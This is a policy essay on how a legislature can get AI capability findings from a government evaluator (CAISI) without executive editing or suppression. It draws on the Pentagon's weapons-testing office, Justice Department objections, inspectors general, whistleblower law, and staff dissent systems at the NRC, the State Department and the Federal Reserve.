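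Suppose CAISI's staff conclude on April 5 that a model exceeds the threshold for biological weapons assistance. Under ordinary clearance, the commerce secretary's office might change "exceeds" to "approaches", and OMB might ask for a delay until the president announces a new AI policy. The committee would read the softened version in September without knowing about the edit or the delay. With a direct report, it would read the staff's original wording in April, with the secretary's objections attached.

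The drafter first has to decide who receives the report. A committee that writes AI policy will understand a finding best, but a committee that sets the budget has more power over the department. Timing is harder, because an agency head who gets the report first can respond to an emergency and catch errors, but can also use the time to talk the evaluator out of the conclusion. A ban on edits has to cover drafts, because a superior who knows the deadline will ask for changes before anyone signs. The evaluator also needs a right to testify, since legislators will have questions the report doesn't answer. That right should let the evaluator speak without clearance, because clearance rules can apply to testimony as well as reports.

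### The Pentagon's weapons tester

The closest precedent is the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who judges whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The military services want to field those weapons and contractors want to sell them, so an adverse report angers powerful groups. According to a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), the Senate voted 91 to 5 in 1983 to create the post. The Senate was responding to scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

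Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the director at any time, but must tell both houses why. The director can see any Pentagon record the work requires. The director's annual report is due by January 31. The military services may comment on it, but their comments go in an appendix, and the director can issue the report without late comments.

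A second law, the U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, covers individual weapons. After testing a major weapon, the director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon can't decide to move beyond a small first production run until the congressional defense committees receive that report.

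| Choice | Rule for the Pentagon's tester | How an official could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Program reports go to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses | Rely on members who want the weapon built |
| Timing | The annual report goes to the Secretary of Defense and Congress together | Make the decision before January 31 |
| Edits | The committees' copy of a program report must match the Secretary's exactly, though the Secretary may attach comments | Persuade the director to soften the text before sending it to anyone |
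| Questions | The director must give committees the information they request | Ask the president to replace the director |

The production rule is well designed because a late report delays a weapon the Pentagon wants, so nobody has to sue or hold a hearing to get the report. The director has no veto, since the Pentagon may still buy a weapon that failed its tests. Congress could do something similar for AI by barring federal agencies from buying or deploying a model until the committees have the evaluator's finding. Private sales could continue, but a developer that wanted government contracts would have a reason to press for the report.

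The Sergeant York gun shows how a report can influence a decision. After tests in 1985, the director judged that the gun didn't adequately protect the troops it was meant to cover, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it that August. Because Weinberger made the decision rather than Congress, the case is better evidence for independent testing than for reporting directly to Congress.

### A public edition and a controlled one

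Since 1994, the law has required the director to send Congress an unclassified version of any classified annual report. In December 2021, the trade press reported that the office would restrict what it disclosed about weapons programs. Its next annual report came in a public edition and a controlled one. The 1994 rule didn't cover the controlled edition, because controlled information isn't classified, though officials limit who may see it. A year later, Congress required the director to also send it a version that anyone may circulate whenever the report is classified or controlled.

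A 2016 law set the annual reporting duty to end after January 2021, but Congress extended it twice and then made it permanent, as the amendment notes in the U.S. Code show. If a reporting duty has an expiry date, a hostile department can escape it simply by waiting.

By July 31, 2026, the office had taken all its annual reports off its public website. Readers now need a military access card to see them there. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. This argument has some merit, since harmless facts can reveal something sensitive when combined. But foreign governments had years to copy the old reports, so removing them mostly inconveniences Americans. On August 17, the watchdog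 group POGO found that the office had removed the links but left the files in place, and POGO posted its own copies.

The law on the annual report requires an open version to go to Congress but doesn't mention a website, though Defense News describes online publication as a legal obligation. A drafter could avoid this disagreement by requiring delivery and publication in the same clause, by the same date. Until then, any member of Congress who receives the open version can post it.

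The office's own director, Amy Henninger, ordered the reports removed, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. Rules that stop superiors from interfering can't help when the protected official makes the decision. A reporting duty for an AI evaluator should therefore bind the director as well as the department.

### The order to cut the staff

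On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganization of the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cited "non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons as the reason. The order cut the staff from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth also promised in the order that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

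Sources differ on the testing office's size before the cuts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The letter from Warren's office gives a starting figure of 126. By either count, the testing office lost most of its civilian positions within weeks.

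The number of weapons programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173. The reasons ranged from canceled and merged programs to internal decisions that oversight was no longer needed, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The remaining staff told GAO they had taken on programs in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the department stopped a support contract. They feared that troops would receive weapons with undocumented flaws.

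Before the order, the law said that the director "shall have sufficient professional staff", but it gave no number, so the Secretary could treat 46 people as sufficient. Anything Congress had not written into law was "non-statutory" and therefore marked for removal. A legislature that wants an AI evaluator to keep testing biology should name biology in the statute and set a minimum staff or budget that anyone can check.

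Congress responded with a law on December 18, 2025, that required the Secretary to request enough money for the office and let the director hire outside research centers. It also barred the Secretary from shrinking seven named testing programs until September 30, 2027, unless the department sends the committees a plan and waits 30 days. Some of the civilian positions had returned by January, although there is no evidence that the law caused this.

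The same law that protected the testing office's budget also limited its authority over some weapons programs. New software programs, and any others the Secretary designates, can skip the operational test that normally comes before full production. The director can still study their data, but can't require a test plan or approve one in advance.

Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 that the Pentagon still wasn't meeting the new requirements. Congress had demanded an analysis of the cuts, which the Pentagon had not delivered as of May. Warren and Norcross asked 26 questions and set a deadline of August 26, but as members of the minority, they couldn't compel answers, and neither could the Democrats who wrote about CAISI that summer.

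The letter does not accuse the department of rewriting a test finding, and the office still issued DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* after the cuts. Reporting directly to Congress seems to have protected the wording and delivery of findings better than the office's ability to produce them. It also helped Congress measure the damage, since years of published reports and program lists gave GAO and legislators a baseline. But it gave the office no way to stop the cuts, and Congress took almost seven months to legislate.

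### The president's objection

In 2007, Congress told the chief privacy officer of the Department of Homeland Security to report to it directly, "without any prior comment or amendment" by the department or OMB. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions federal agencies treat as binding, objected the following year. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Direct Reporting Requirement in Section 802(e)(1)* (2008) argues in four steps:

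1. The Constitution gives executive power to the president, who can exercise it only through subordinates and is responsible for what they do.
2. The president must therefore be able to supervise them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on the president's power to remove postmasters.
3. A law that stops the president from correcting a subordinate's report interferes with supervision in the same way as a law that prevents dismissal. A ban on comments from the department and OMB has this effect, because the president supervises through them.
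4. The president also has authority over classified and privileged information, and can't protect it if nobody may amend a report that discloses it.

The lawyers then read the statute as narrowly as they could. Because it banned comments and amendments, they concluded that the department could still review drafts, and that officials could comment as long as the final report didn't reflect what they said. They also concluded that if the president's review produced changes, the privacy officer had to be free to accept them, and the ban did not apply. In March 2008, the department told Congress that it wouldn't enforce the ban. Congress could no longer assume that a report under the privacy officer's name was in the officer's own words.

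Administrations of both parties have made similar objections. In 1977 and 1988, the Justice Department opposed direct reporting by inspectors general, and both times Congress deleted the clause. The Clinton administration objected to a nearly identical provision in 1998. Under President Obama, the Department of Justice (2010) warned that a bill would be unconstitutional if it let intelligence employees decide for themselves to give Congress classified information. The 2008 opinion also repeats older advice against laws that require an agency to report to the president and Congress at the same time. The Pentagon tester's annual report could face that objection.

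The duty proposed earlier would require CAISI to send each finding to the committees as the staff signed it. Unless that duty is changed, it would probably meet the same response. The commerce secretary's lawyers could cite the 2008 opinion and tell the director to accept edits.

### The reply

The best rules for reporting directly to a legislature separate facts from policy. In 2003, Congress was debating a prescription drug benefit for Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. Members asked Medicare's chief actuary, Richard Foster, for cost estimates. His superior, Thomas Scully, ordered him not to provide several of them and told a congressional aide that he would "fire [Foster] so fast his head would spin". After Congress passed the bill, the administration projected that the benefit would cost $534 billion over ten years, $134 billion more than Congress's own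 budget office had estimated, according to California Healthline's *CMS Did Not Violate Law by Barring Medicare Cost Estimates*.

GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services Chief Actuary's Communications with Congress* (2004) concluded that the department couldn't lawfully pay Scully's salary for the period of the ban. A clause in the annual spending laws withholds pay from any official who stops an employee from communicating with Congress. The administration's lawyers argued that applying the clause would violate the president's right to supervise. GAO replied that a president may choose who states the administration's position or recommends legislation, but that Congress had asked Foster for estimates and technical help. This information was neither classified nor part of a private policy debate, since the administration had already published its plan. GAO also thought the president's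 interest had to be weighed against Congress's need for information to write laws.

A capability finding, such as "this model can disable a hospital network," resembles Foster's estimates more than it resembles a policy. A president can fairly want to control a recommendation, such as "the government should restrict it," but the objection is weaker if the evaluator reports only findings. An official who only tests models has a limited job, like the independent prosecutor in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), whom the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect from dismissal. The 2008 opinion relies partly on the privacy officer's broad policymaking duties, which it distinguishes from the prosecutor's.

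A 1912 law also protects federal employees' right to give Congress information, according to *Agency Prohibiting a Federal Officer from Providing Accurate Cost Information* (Maskell, 2004), a memorandum for the Congressional Research Service. Congress passed the law after two presidents had ordered employees to speak to Congress only through their department heads. Maskell also notes that executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice confidential, doesn't generally cover agency staff.

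The reply has limits. GAO works for Congress and the Office of Legal Counsel works for the executive, and no court has settled their dispute. The department's inspector general found that Scully broke no law. In 2020 and 2021, the Supreme Court struck down limits on the president's power to dismiss the heads of two agencies, which supports the executive's position. An AI finding may also contain classified details, and GAO concedes that Congress's claim to those is weaker.

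A drafter can still make the duty harder to refuse. The law could let the secretary attach comments of any length, as the Pentagon's rules do, so that the president's view reaches Congress without replacing the evaluator's. It could let officials remove classified details if they mark each removal, and require a note to the committees whenever a superior asks for any other change. An existing law requires a department to tell Congress within 30 days if it decides on constitutional grounds not to enforce a statute, so Congress would at least learn of an open refusal. Congress could avoid the objection altogether by giving some of the testing to GAO, which isn't under the president's control, but GAO would need specialists and access to the models.

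Foster's case also shows why a duty to report works better than a right to speak. The law protected him from dismissal without cause, but he still obeyed. Maskell explains that employees who defy a direct order risk a charge of insubordination, so the usual advice is to obey first and challenge the order later. An evaluator whose reporting deadline is set by statute can tell a superior that staying silent would break the law.

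### Whether legislators will act

A timely finding is useful only if someone reads it and responds. Late reports are easy to identify, as with the Pentagon's missing analysis of its cuts, but nobody records which reports go unread. Congress sometimes decides that it has asked for too many reports. For example, a House Armed Services Committee draft of the 2027 defense bill would repeal several reporting and briefing requirements on intelligence. AI findings should be easier to manage, since CAISI produces so few that a committee could read them all if each began with the threshold, the result and the signers' names.

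Legislators may understand a finding and still not want it. Defense Daily reported that during one round of procurement reform, the armed services committees planned to examine anyone who could slow down weapons purchases, and they started with the operational test office. Members who represent places where contractors build weapons have an obvious reason to dislike bad news about those weapons. Members whose districts depend on AI companies or data centers would be in a similar position. A committee that wants a finding kept quiet, as the department does, may take no action on the report.

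A committee that does want to act can hold a hearing, which takes little effort and puts the evaluator's answers on the public record. It can also subpoena drafts and emails, but enforcing a subpoena against the executive can take years. Funding is usually the strongest tool. Congress can refuse to fund an activity until a report arrives, or write a condition into the department's budget, as it did when it barred the use of funds to pay officials who silence their staff. However, a funding condition needs a majority in both houses and usually the president's signature, so it suits a long dispute better than an imminent model launch.

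Most of these powers belong to the majority. In 2017, the Office of Legal Counsel said that individual members have no more right to agency information than people who file freedom-of-information requests, according to the American Constitution Society (2026). A law should therefore send each finding to the committee's chair and its senior minority member at the same time. If it names only "the committee", the chair could keep the finding from the minority.

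The minority can then use whatever procedures it has. After Foster's case became public in 2004, Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee used a little-known rule on calling witnesses to force a second hearing, according to California Healthline's *Bush Administration Officials Testify Regarding Foster's Medicare Claims*. By then the drug benefit was law. Each house could adopt a rule letting a quarter of a committee's members call a hearing within 14 days of an AI evaluator's adverse finding. A majority could later waive or repeal the rule, but would have to do so publicly.

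### Where the government controls the majority

In a parliamentary system, the government normally holds power because most members of the elected house support it. Most of the legislators who received an adverse finding from the AI Security Institute would therefore belong to the party of the minister it embarrassed. In Britain, the governing party usually has a majority on the House of Commons select committees that examine departments. These committees can call for witnesses and papers, but under government guidance, civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers and under their direction. The institute's staff are civil servants, so a right to testify would change little unless the law exempted them from that rule.

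In Britain, Parliament can pass whatever reporting law it likes, and no equivalent of the 2008 opinion could set it aside. The constitutional problem is therefore smaller, but the political one is larger because a government with a secure majority can block or repeal the law.

Britain has a working model of direct reporting. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, is an officer of the House of Commons and reports to it on how departments spend money. Ministers can't edit the reports, and by convention an opposition member chairs the committee that examines them. An AI evaluator could have similar status, but it would leave the department that now provides its funding, secure facilities and easy contact with the intelligence agencies. A smaller change would keep the evaluator in its department and require it to send each finding to the Comptroller, who would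 pass it to the committee.

Opposition members who knew of a finding could then ask the Speaker for an urgent question, which doesn't require winning a vote and, if granted, brings a minister to the Commons to answer the same day. A minister who answers badly can keep the job, since the majority will usually stay loyal. But members of the governing party have to defend that answer to their own voters, and if the majority is small, it can matter a great deal when a few of them oppose the government.

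## Using inspectors general

A committee that suspects officials of softening a finding has to prove it, but the department holds the drafts and emails that would serve as proof. An inspector general can obtain them. For example, if the commerce secretary's office changed "exceeds" to "approaches" in the April 5 biology finding, and the lead biologist complained to the Commerce Department's inspector general on April 20, the inspector general could obtain the drafts and emails showing the change.

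The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* entitles the inspector general to timely access to all the department's records on its programs. Another law can limit that access only if it expressly names the inspector general, so a confidentiality promise in a testing agreement wouldn't block access to the drafts. The office can also take sworn statements and subpoena private parties. If the developer had emailed the secretary's office to ask for softer wording, the inspector general could subpoena the developer's copy of the email.

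An inspector general can't subpoena a federal agency. If a department unreasonably refuses to hand over records, the inspector general reports the refusal to the head of the department, who may have ordered it.

Inspectors general also can't order a department to publish a finding or undo an edit. They can't rerun the test, because the developer lent its model to CAISI and the law bars them from running the programs they examine. At most, they could hire specialists to judge whether the evidence supported the staff's wording.

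An investigation also depends on what officials wrote down. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the Census Bureau couldn't document how it had chosen the sites for its 2026 census test, so the office couldn't verify the choice. A law on AI evaluators should therefore require them to keep every draft and a record of who asked for each change.

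### How a complaint reaches Congress

The slowest route is the semiannual report. Each inspector general summarizes the office's work for the six-month periods ending March 31 and September 30, including any attempt to interfere with it. Under the U.S. Code, the inspector general has until October 31 to send the autumn report to the head of the department, who then has 30 days to pass it to Congress with comments. If the inspector general confirmed the biologist's complaint on June 1, the committees might not read about it until November 30, almost eight months after she signed the finding.

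An inspector general who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must report it immediately to the head of the department, who has seven calendar days to send the report to Congress, again with any comments. People call this a seven-day letter. In the example, the committees would have it by June 8. The inspector general decides which problems are serious enough, and inspectors general seldom use the power. In October 2019, the acting inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency sent a seven-day letter because the administrator's chief of staff was refusing to cooperate with the office.

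Under both routes, the head of the department delivers the document to Congress. But an inspector general who recommends corrective action must send the recommendation directly to the committees as well as to the department. The office must also post it online within three days, leaving out anything that other laws protect. A recommendation that the department restore the word "exceeds" would come close to publishing the finding, unless officials had classified it.

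The department can still ignore the recommendation. Of the 127 recommendations that Commerce's inspector general made in fiscal 2024, 48 were still outstanding in March 2026. It had also not carried out two recommendations from a December 2021 review of how it responds to complaints made to the inspector general's hotline.

Intelligence employees and contractors have a separate route for reporting an "urgent concern". The term covers serious abuses or violations of law in an intelligence activity, and false statements to Congress about one, but not policy disagreements. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. If it does, the agency's head has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. An employee whose complaint is rejected may contact the committees directly, but must first notify the agency's head through the inspector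 general and follow the head's instructions on handling secrets.

### The 2019 complaint about Ukraine

The best-known use of the urgent-concern route began with a phone call on July 25, 2019, in which President Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. An intelligence officer complained about the call to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies as a group.

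| Date in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 12 | The officer files the complaint |
| August 26 | Atkinson judges it credible and urgent and sends it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence |
| September 2 | Maguire's seven days run out, and he hasn't forwarded it |
| September 3 | The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises that he doesn't have to |
| September 9 | Atkinson tells the intelligence committees that the complaint exists, but not what it concerns |
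| September 13 | The House committee's chair, Adam Schiff, subpoenas it |
| September 18 | The Washington Post reports that it involves the president and a foreign leader |
| September 25 | The White House publishes its record of the call, and the committees receive the complaint |
| September 26 | The House committee releases a redacted version to the public |

The inspector general decided that the complaint was an "urgent concern," but the official who had to deliver it asked the government's lawyers, who disagreed. They argued that the president's diplomatic call wasn't an intelligence activity under the director's authority, so the seven-day deadline did not apply. Dozens of inspectors general protested that this could discourage future complaints.

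Atkinson's letter of September 9 was decisive because it gave the committee a specific document to demand and a missed deadline to complain about. The officer had given a committee aide a vague outline before filing, but the aide's recollection would have been a poor basis for a subpoena. A test register would do for capability findings something similar to what the letter did for the complaint.

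It also mattered who received the letter, because a chair from the president's party could have ignored it. Schiff was a Democrat with a House majority behind him, and he made his subpoena public. Newspapers then reported what the complaint was about, and within two weeks of the subpoena, withholding the complaint had become more damaging than releasing it.

Atkinson lost his job for it. In April 2020, Trump told Congress that he was removing Atkinson and immediately put him on leave, so Atkinson could not work during the 30 days' notice required by law.

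An evaluator at the NSA might fare worse under the same procedure. In 2022, Congress reworded the definition of an urgent concern, which weakens the argument about the director's authority. But the complaint must still concern an intelligence activity, and the agency's lawyers could argue that testing a commercial AI model isn't one. They could also argue that a dispute over the danger threshold is a policy disagreement. A legislature could prevent both arguments by stating that withholding or altering a signed capability finding is always an urgent concern.

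### The removals of January 2025

After Atkinson's removal, Congress required presidents to give a "substantive rationale", with detailed and case-specific reasons, at least 30 days before removing an inspector general. On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump removed about 17 inspectors general without notifying Congress, in emails that cited changing priorities.

Eight of the removed inspectors general sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the removals had broken the law, but refused to reinstate the plaintiffs. She reasoned that the president could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later, so they hadn't shown the irreparable harm needed for reinstatement. None of the eight appears to have returned to office by December 2026.

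The ruling shows that a notice requirement alone is weak protection, because a president who ignores it may lose in court and the removal may still stand. Congress could instead delay any removal until 30 days after it receives proper notice, which would at least let the inspector general finish an urgent report. The executive branch would probably object, but a delay would interfere less with the president's power than a ban on removal without cause.

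The offices still operate, though an acting head leads the one at Commerce. Commerce OIG's *Performing the Duties of Inspector General* identifies him as Duane Townsend, a federal criminal investigator since 1994 who joined the office in 2013. His experience is somewhat reassuring, but an official without a permanent appointment may be reluctant to challenge the White House. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Christopher Fox, was a senior adviser to the Director of National Intelligence when the president nominated him, according to a U.S. Senate hearing record. He may be fair, but he would be judging complaints about the office he used to advise.

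### Why it matters where testing sits

Moving tests from CAISI to the NSA changes who can investigate suppression and which legislators hear about it.

| | Tests at CAISI | Tests at the NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | The Commerce Department's | The NSA's own, or the one for the intelligence agencies |
| Committees likely to receive the reports | House Science and Senate Commerce, plus the committees that oversee government operations | The two intelligence committees, and often the armed services committees |
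| Can an agency head block an investigation on security grounds? | No | Yes, the defense secretary apparently can |
| Route with a fixed deadline for judging a complaint | None | Urgent concern |

The general law requires semiannual reports and seven-day letters to go to the "appropriate" committees, without naming them. So the House Science Committee, even after following CAISI for years, might never see a report about the same kind of test at the NSA. A reporting duty should name the committees and require that they keep receiving reports if the testing moves to another agency.

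A department's head and deputy generally may not stop an inspector general's investigation. Congress made exceptions for certain sensitive matters, including national security, at Defense, Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security, and for the intelligence agencies. Officials who use these powers must explain their decision to Congress. Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's civilian cyber agency are responsible for the classified benchmarking, so in each case a department head could block an investigation, though the commerce secretary could not.

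The White House has no inspector general, but the National Cyber Director, who reportedly helped to order the publication halt, works there, as do the officials to whom CAISI now reportedly answers. Commerce's inspector general could obtain the department's copies of any instruction but would have no clear right to White House records, and an instruction given by telephone might leave no record.

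### Protecting the person who complains

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers CAISI's staff. It bars retaliation against federal employees who reveal lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since 2012 it has also protected employees who reveal censorship of research or technical information, if they reasonably believe that the censorship will lead to one of those harms. Congress defined censorship as any effort to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress" the work, which fits well with softening a finding about an AI model's capabilities. The act doesn't protect employees who publish classified material, but they may take such material to an inspector general.

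That act does not cover NSA staff. Separate rules protect them when they report to approved recipients, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees, but not when they go to the press.

A recent case at the Commerce Department shows how the protection works and how long it can take. Senior officials at FirstNet Authority, which runs a communications network for emergency services, altered and withheld documents that the inspector general's auditors had requested. They also intimidated staff who spoke to the auditors, and one official retaliated against an employee who had given information to the inspector general's office. That official eventually resigned. The employee regained a senior post, was promoted and had negative ratings removed.

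Commerce OIG first referred the interference to the Justice Department in March 2024 and closed the investigation 21 months later, in December 2025. Prosecutors declined the case on the day they received it, and did the same when the office referred it again. An evaluator with a similar complaint would probably not get her job back until long after the model had gone on sale.

In another case, the office rejected a retaliation claim because the agency showed by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. That standard is demanding for an employer. An agency that transferred a scientist the week after she signed an adverse finding would find the move hard to defend unless the paperwork predated the finding. The administration's plan to remove job protections from some federal employees could weaken these rights for any evaluators it covers.

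Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute have a rougher equivalent. As civil servants, they can complain under the Civil Service Code, first inside the department and then to the independent Civil Service Commission. The Commission can recommend a remedy but can't impose one. Whistleblowing law also protects some disclosures to the Comptroller and Auditor General.

### No known review of the 2026 halt

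No inspector general appears to have opened a review of the halt in CAISI's reports. *Audit of NIST's Oversight of Semiconductor Incentives Program Disbursements* (Scott, 2026) announced an audit of the institute's chip subsidies in August. In early November, Commerce OIG's newest work included a NIST audit about manufacturing grants, listed alongside its *FY 2026 Audit of the Department's Compliance with Geospatial Data Act Requirements*. Commerce OIG's *Audits and Evaluations* listed nothing about CAISI between September 21 and November 16. Inspectors general announce audits but often keep investigations private until they end, so a confidential inquiry is possible.

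The Commerce Department's inspector general can review technical work much like CAISI's. *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management* (Smith, 2026) describes an audit that criticized how NIST runs its public catalog of software flaws. But inspectors general choose their own cases, and someone usually has to ask. Neither Budd (2026) nor Khanna (2026) asked for an inspector general's review in his letter about CAISI, though other legislators have done so in other disputes. In March, the Office of Representative Walkinshaw (2026) published a letter asking two inspectors general to investigate after the acting head of the civilian cyber agency had a new internal unit examine a dispute with his own staff.

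Asking a department's inspector general might work better than asking its secretary. In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). By contrast, the department's inspector general reported no interference or delays for the six months ending in March.

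Even so, a legal right to records doesn't guarantee access to them. GAO has such a right too, yet *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four agencies, including the Commerce Department's weather and ocean agency, gave GAO incomplete information and two didn't engage with it.

If Commerce's inspector general investigated the halt, they might find no broken rule, because no law required CAISI to publish. The inspector general could still call the decision mismanagement, but the secretary could answer that it was a policy choice. A reporting duty would give the inspector general something definite to check, such as whether each finding was released on time and in the words the staff had signed. Congress could require that check every year, so that it would not depend on a frightened employee coming forward.

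## Publishing dissents by evaluators' staff

An inspector general can prove that officials softened a finding, but usually months after readers have relied on it. A dissent published with the finding shows readers that day that it is contested. If officials softened the April 5 biology finding, the lead biologist could attach a page saying that she ran the tests and thinks the model exceeds the threshold, and listing the scores that convinced her. The official wording would stand, but readers would know why she disagreed.

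Dissents are less necessary when the law requires findings to be published exactly as the staff signed them. They still matter if the law lets the department decide the final wording, or if a director has pressed the team to agree before anyone signs.

A dissent doesn't prove suppression, because the disagreement may be honest. A dissenter may also think a finding is too harsh. The developer would immediately quote that dissent, and a department that disliked an adverse finding might encourage a friendly employee to write one. Limiting the right to publish a dissent to people who worked on the test would make it harder for the department to do this.

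The right to dissent probably has most of its effect before publication. A supervisor who wants to soften a word must either persuade the biologist or see her objection published beside the edited text, and may leave the word alone. But a supervisor might also edit more freely, reasoning that the biologist can always put her objection in an attachment that few people read.

### Signatures, release and replies

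A signed dissent carries more weight because readers can check the author's expertise and see that she is taking a risk. Anonymity encourages people who would otherwise stay silent, but readers can't tell whether the author led the test or barely took part. Automatic release stops a department from withholding a dissent. Release at the author's request lets her avoid publicity but gives her supervisor time to talk her out of publishing. Someone senior should have to reply by a set date, or readers will have to settle a technical dispute by themselves.

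Existing systems combine these choices differently.

| | Nuclear regulator's differing professional opinions | State Department's Dissent Channel | Federal Reserve's votes on interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Named or anonymous | Named, but the department protects the name | Named |
| Publication | Possible if the author asks | None | Automatic |
| Reply | A senior official decides after a panel's review | Senior officials reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days | None required |

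### Formal objections at the nuclear regulator

Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, can object at two stages. Those who help write or review a draft can file a "non-concurrence" when it reaches them for approval. Once the agency has settled its position, any employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion. A panel reviews it, an official decides, and the author can appeal to the agency's top career manager.

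Staff seldom use the later stage. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, or two to three a year, and had decided 24 of them. It doesn't appear to have published the share that changed a decision. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, argues that the number filed doesn't measure success, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep the procedure even if it never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. A legislature that wants to know whether dissents correct bad findings would need to see the outcome of each dissent.

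Harrison recommended telling people more about outcomes. He noted that the Food and Drug Administration's staff survey results had improved after it made differing opinions more visible. An agency official who decides against a recommendation must also write a memo explaining why.

The NRC's procedure is slow. Its inspector general found in 2000 that cases could last years, and Harrison found that the agency's tracking data still supported complaints about delay. An AI developer may release a model within weeks of a test, so an evaluator should publish a dissent with the finding and add the reply later.

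The NRC's rules have long promised to protect employees who file dissents from retaliation, but many employees doubt this. The 2000 review found a strong belief among staff that filing would harm their careers. In 2014 the agency was encouraged that only 15% of employees were unwilling to use the procedure. A year later, only 64% believed staff could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. One in five had heard of someone getting a negative reaction in the past year for raising a differing view.

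These surveys mostly measure what people fear. For one study, a former manager of the NRC's programs asked employees who had used the procedure what happened to them. Everyone who answered in 2016 reported being left out of work activities and passed over for advancement, according to Utility Dive. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, itself a critic of the agency, warned that "everyone" could mean a single person. The NRC blacked out parts of the study before releasing it, citing the number of employees who had written objections, whose names the public might already know because the objections were published. Even an agency with thousands of employees had trouble publishing statistics about its dissenters without exposing them.

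### A confidential channel for diplomats

The State Department promises in its rules that dissenting messages will get "serious, high-level review and response". It keeps the messages and their authors' names confidential so that diplomats can criticize a policy without embarrassing the government abroad. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) credits recent messages with prompting new policies and changes to existing ones. Outsiders can't easily check this because the messages remain classified, and even their number is hard to track, according to the Congressional Research Service.

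The State Department's Dissent Channel is poorly suited to exposing suppression because it sends objections to the leaders of the department that made the decision. In July 2021, about two dozen diplomats in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had to subpoena the message and threaten the secretary of state with contempt before its members could read it in 2023. An evaluator with a similar channel would need to send each dissent to the legislative committees when it is filed.

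### Recorded votes at central banks

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, records each member's vote and names those who vote against the decision, but its votes understate how much members disagree. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared votes with transcripts of the meetings from 1989 to 1997. By her corrected figures, voting members spoke against Chairman Alan Greenspan's proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Members who attended without a vote spoke against him 19.3% of the time.

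Meade suggests several reasons. Members may vote against a proposal only when they disagree strongly, and they may worry that frequent dissents would weaken the institution. They may also want to support a chairman who has to defend the decision in Congress. Scientists on a testing team could feel the same loyalty to a director, so a finding without dissents may not have had everyone's support.

Dissent is more common where the chair is less dominant. At the Bank of England, 17% of votes over a period beginning in mid-1998 were dissents.

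### What happened when the Federal Reserve's debates became public

Greenspan told Congress in 1993 that publishing the Federal Open Market Committee's discussions would reduce them to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993 most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay and soon extended the policy to future meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew their words would be published.

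Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied 72 meetings of the Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee from 1989 to 1997 and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement after the Fed decided in 1993 to publish meeting transcripts. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, counted the dissents in Meade's data, excluding 1993.

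| | 1989–1992 (32 meetings) | 1994–1997 (32 meetings) |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken dissents by voting members | 48 | 27 |
| Spoken dissents by governors, who work in Washington | 17 | 5 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |
| Dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 |

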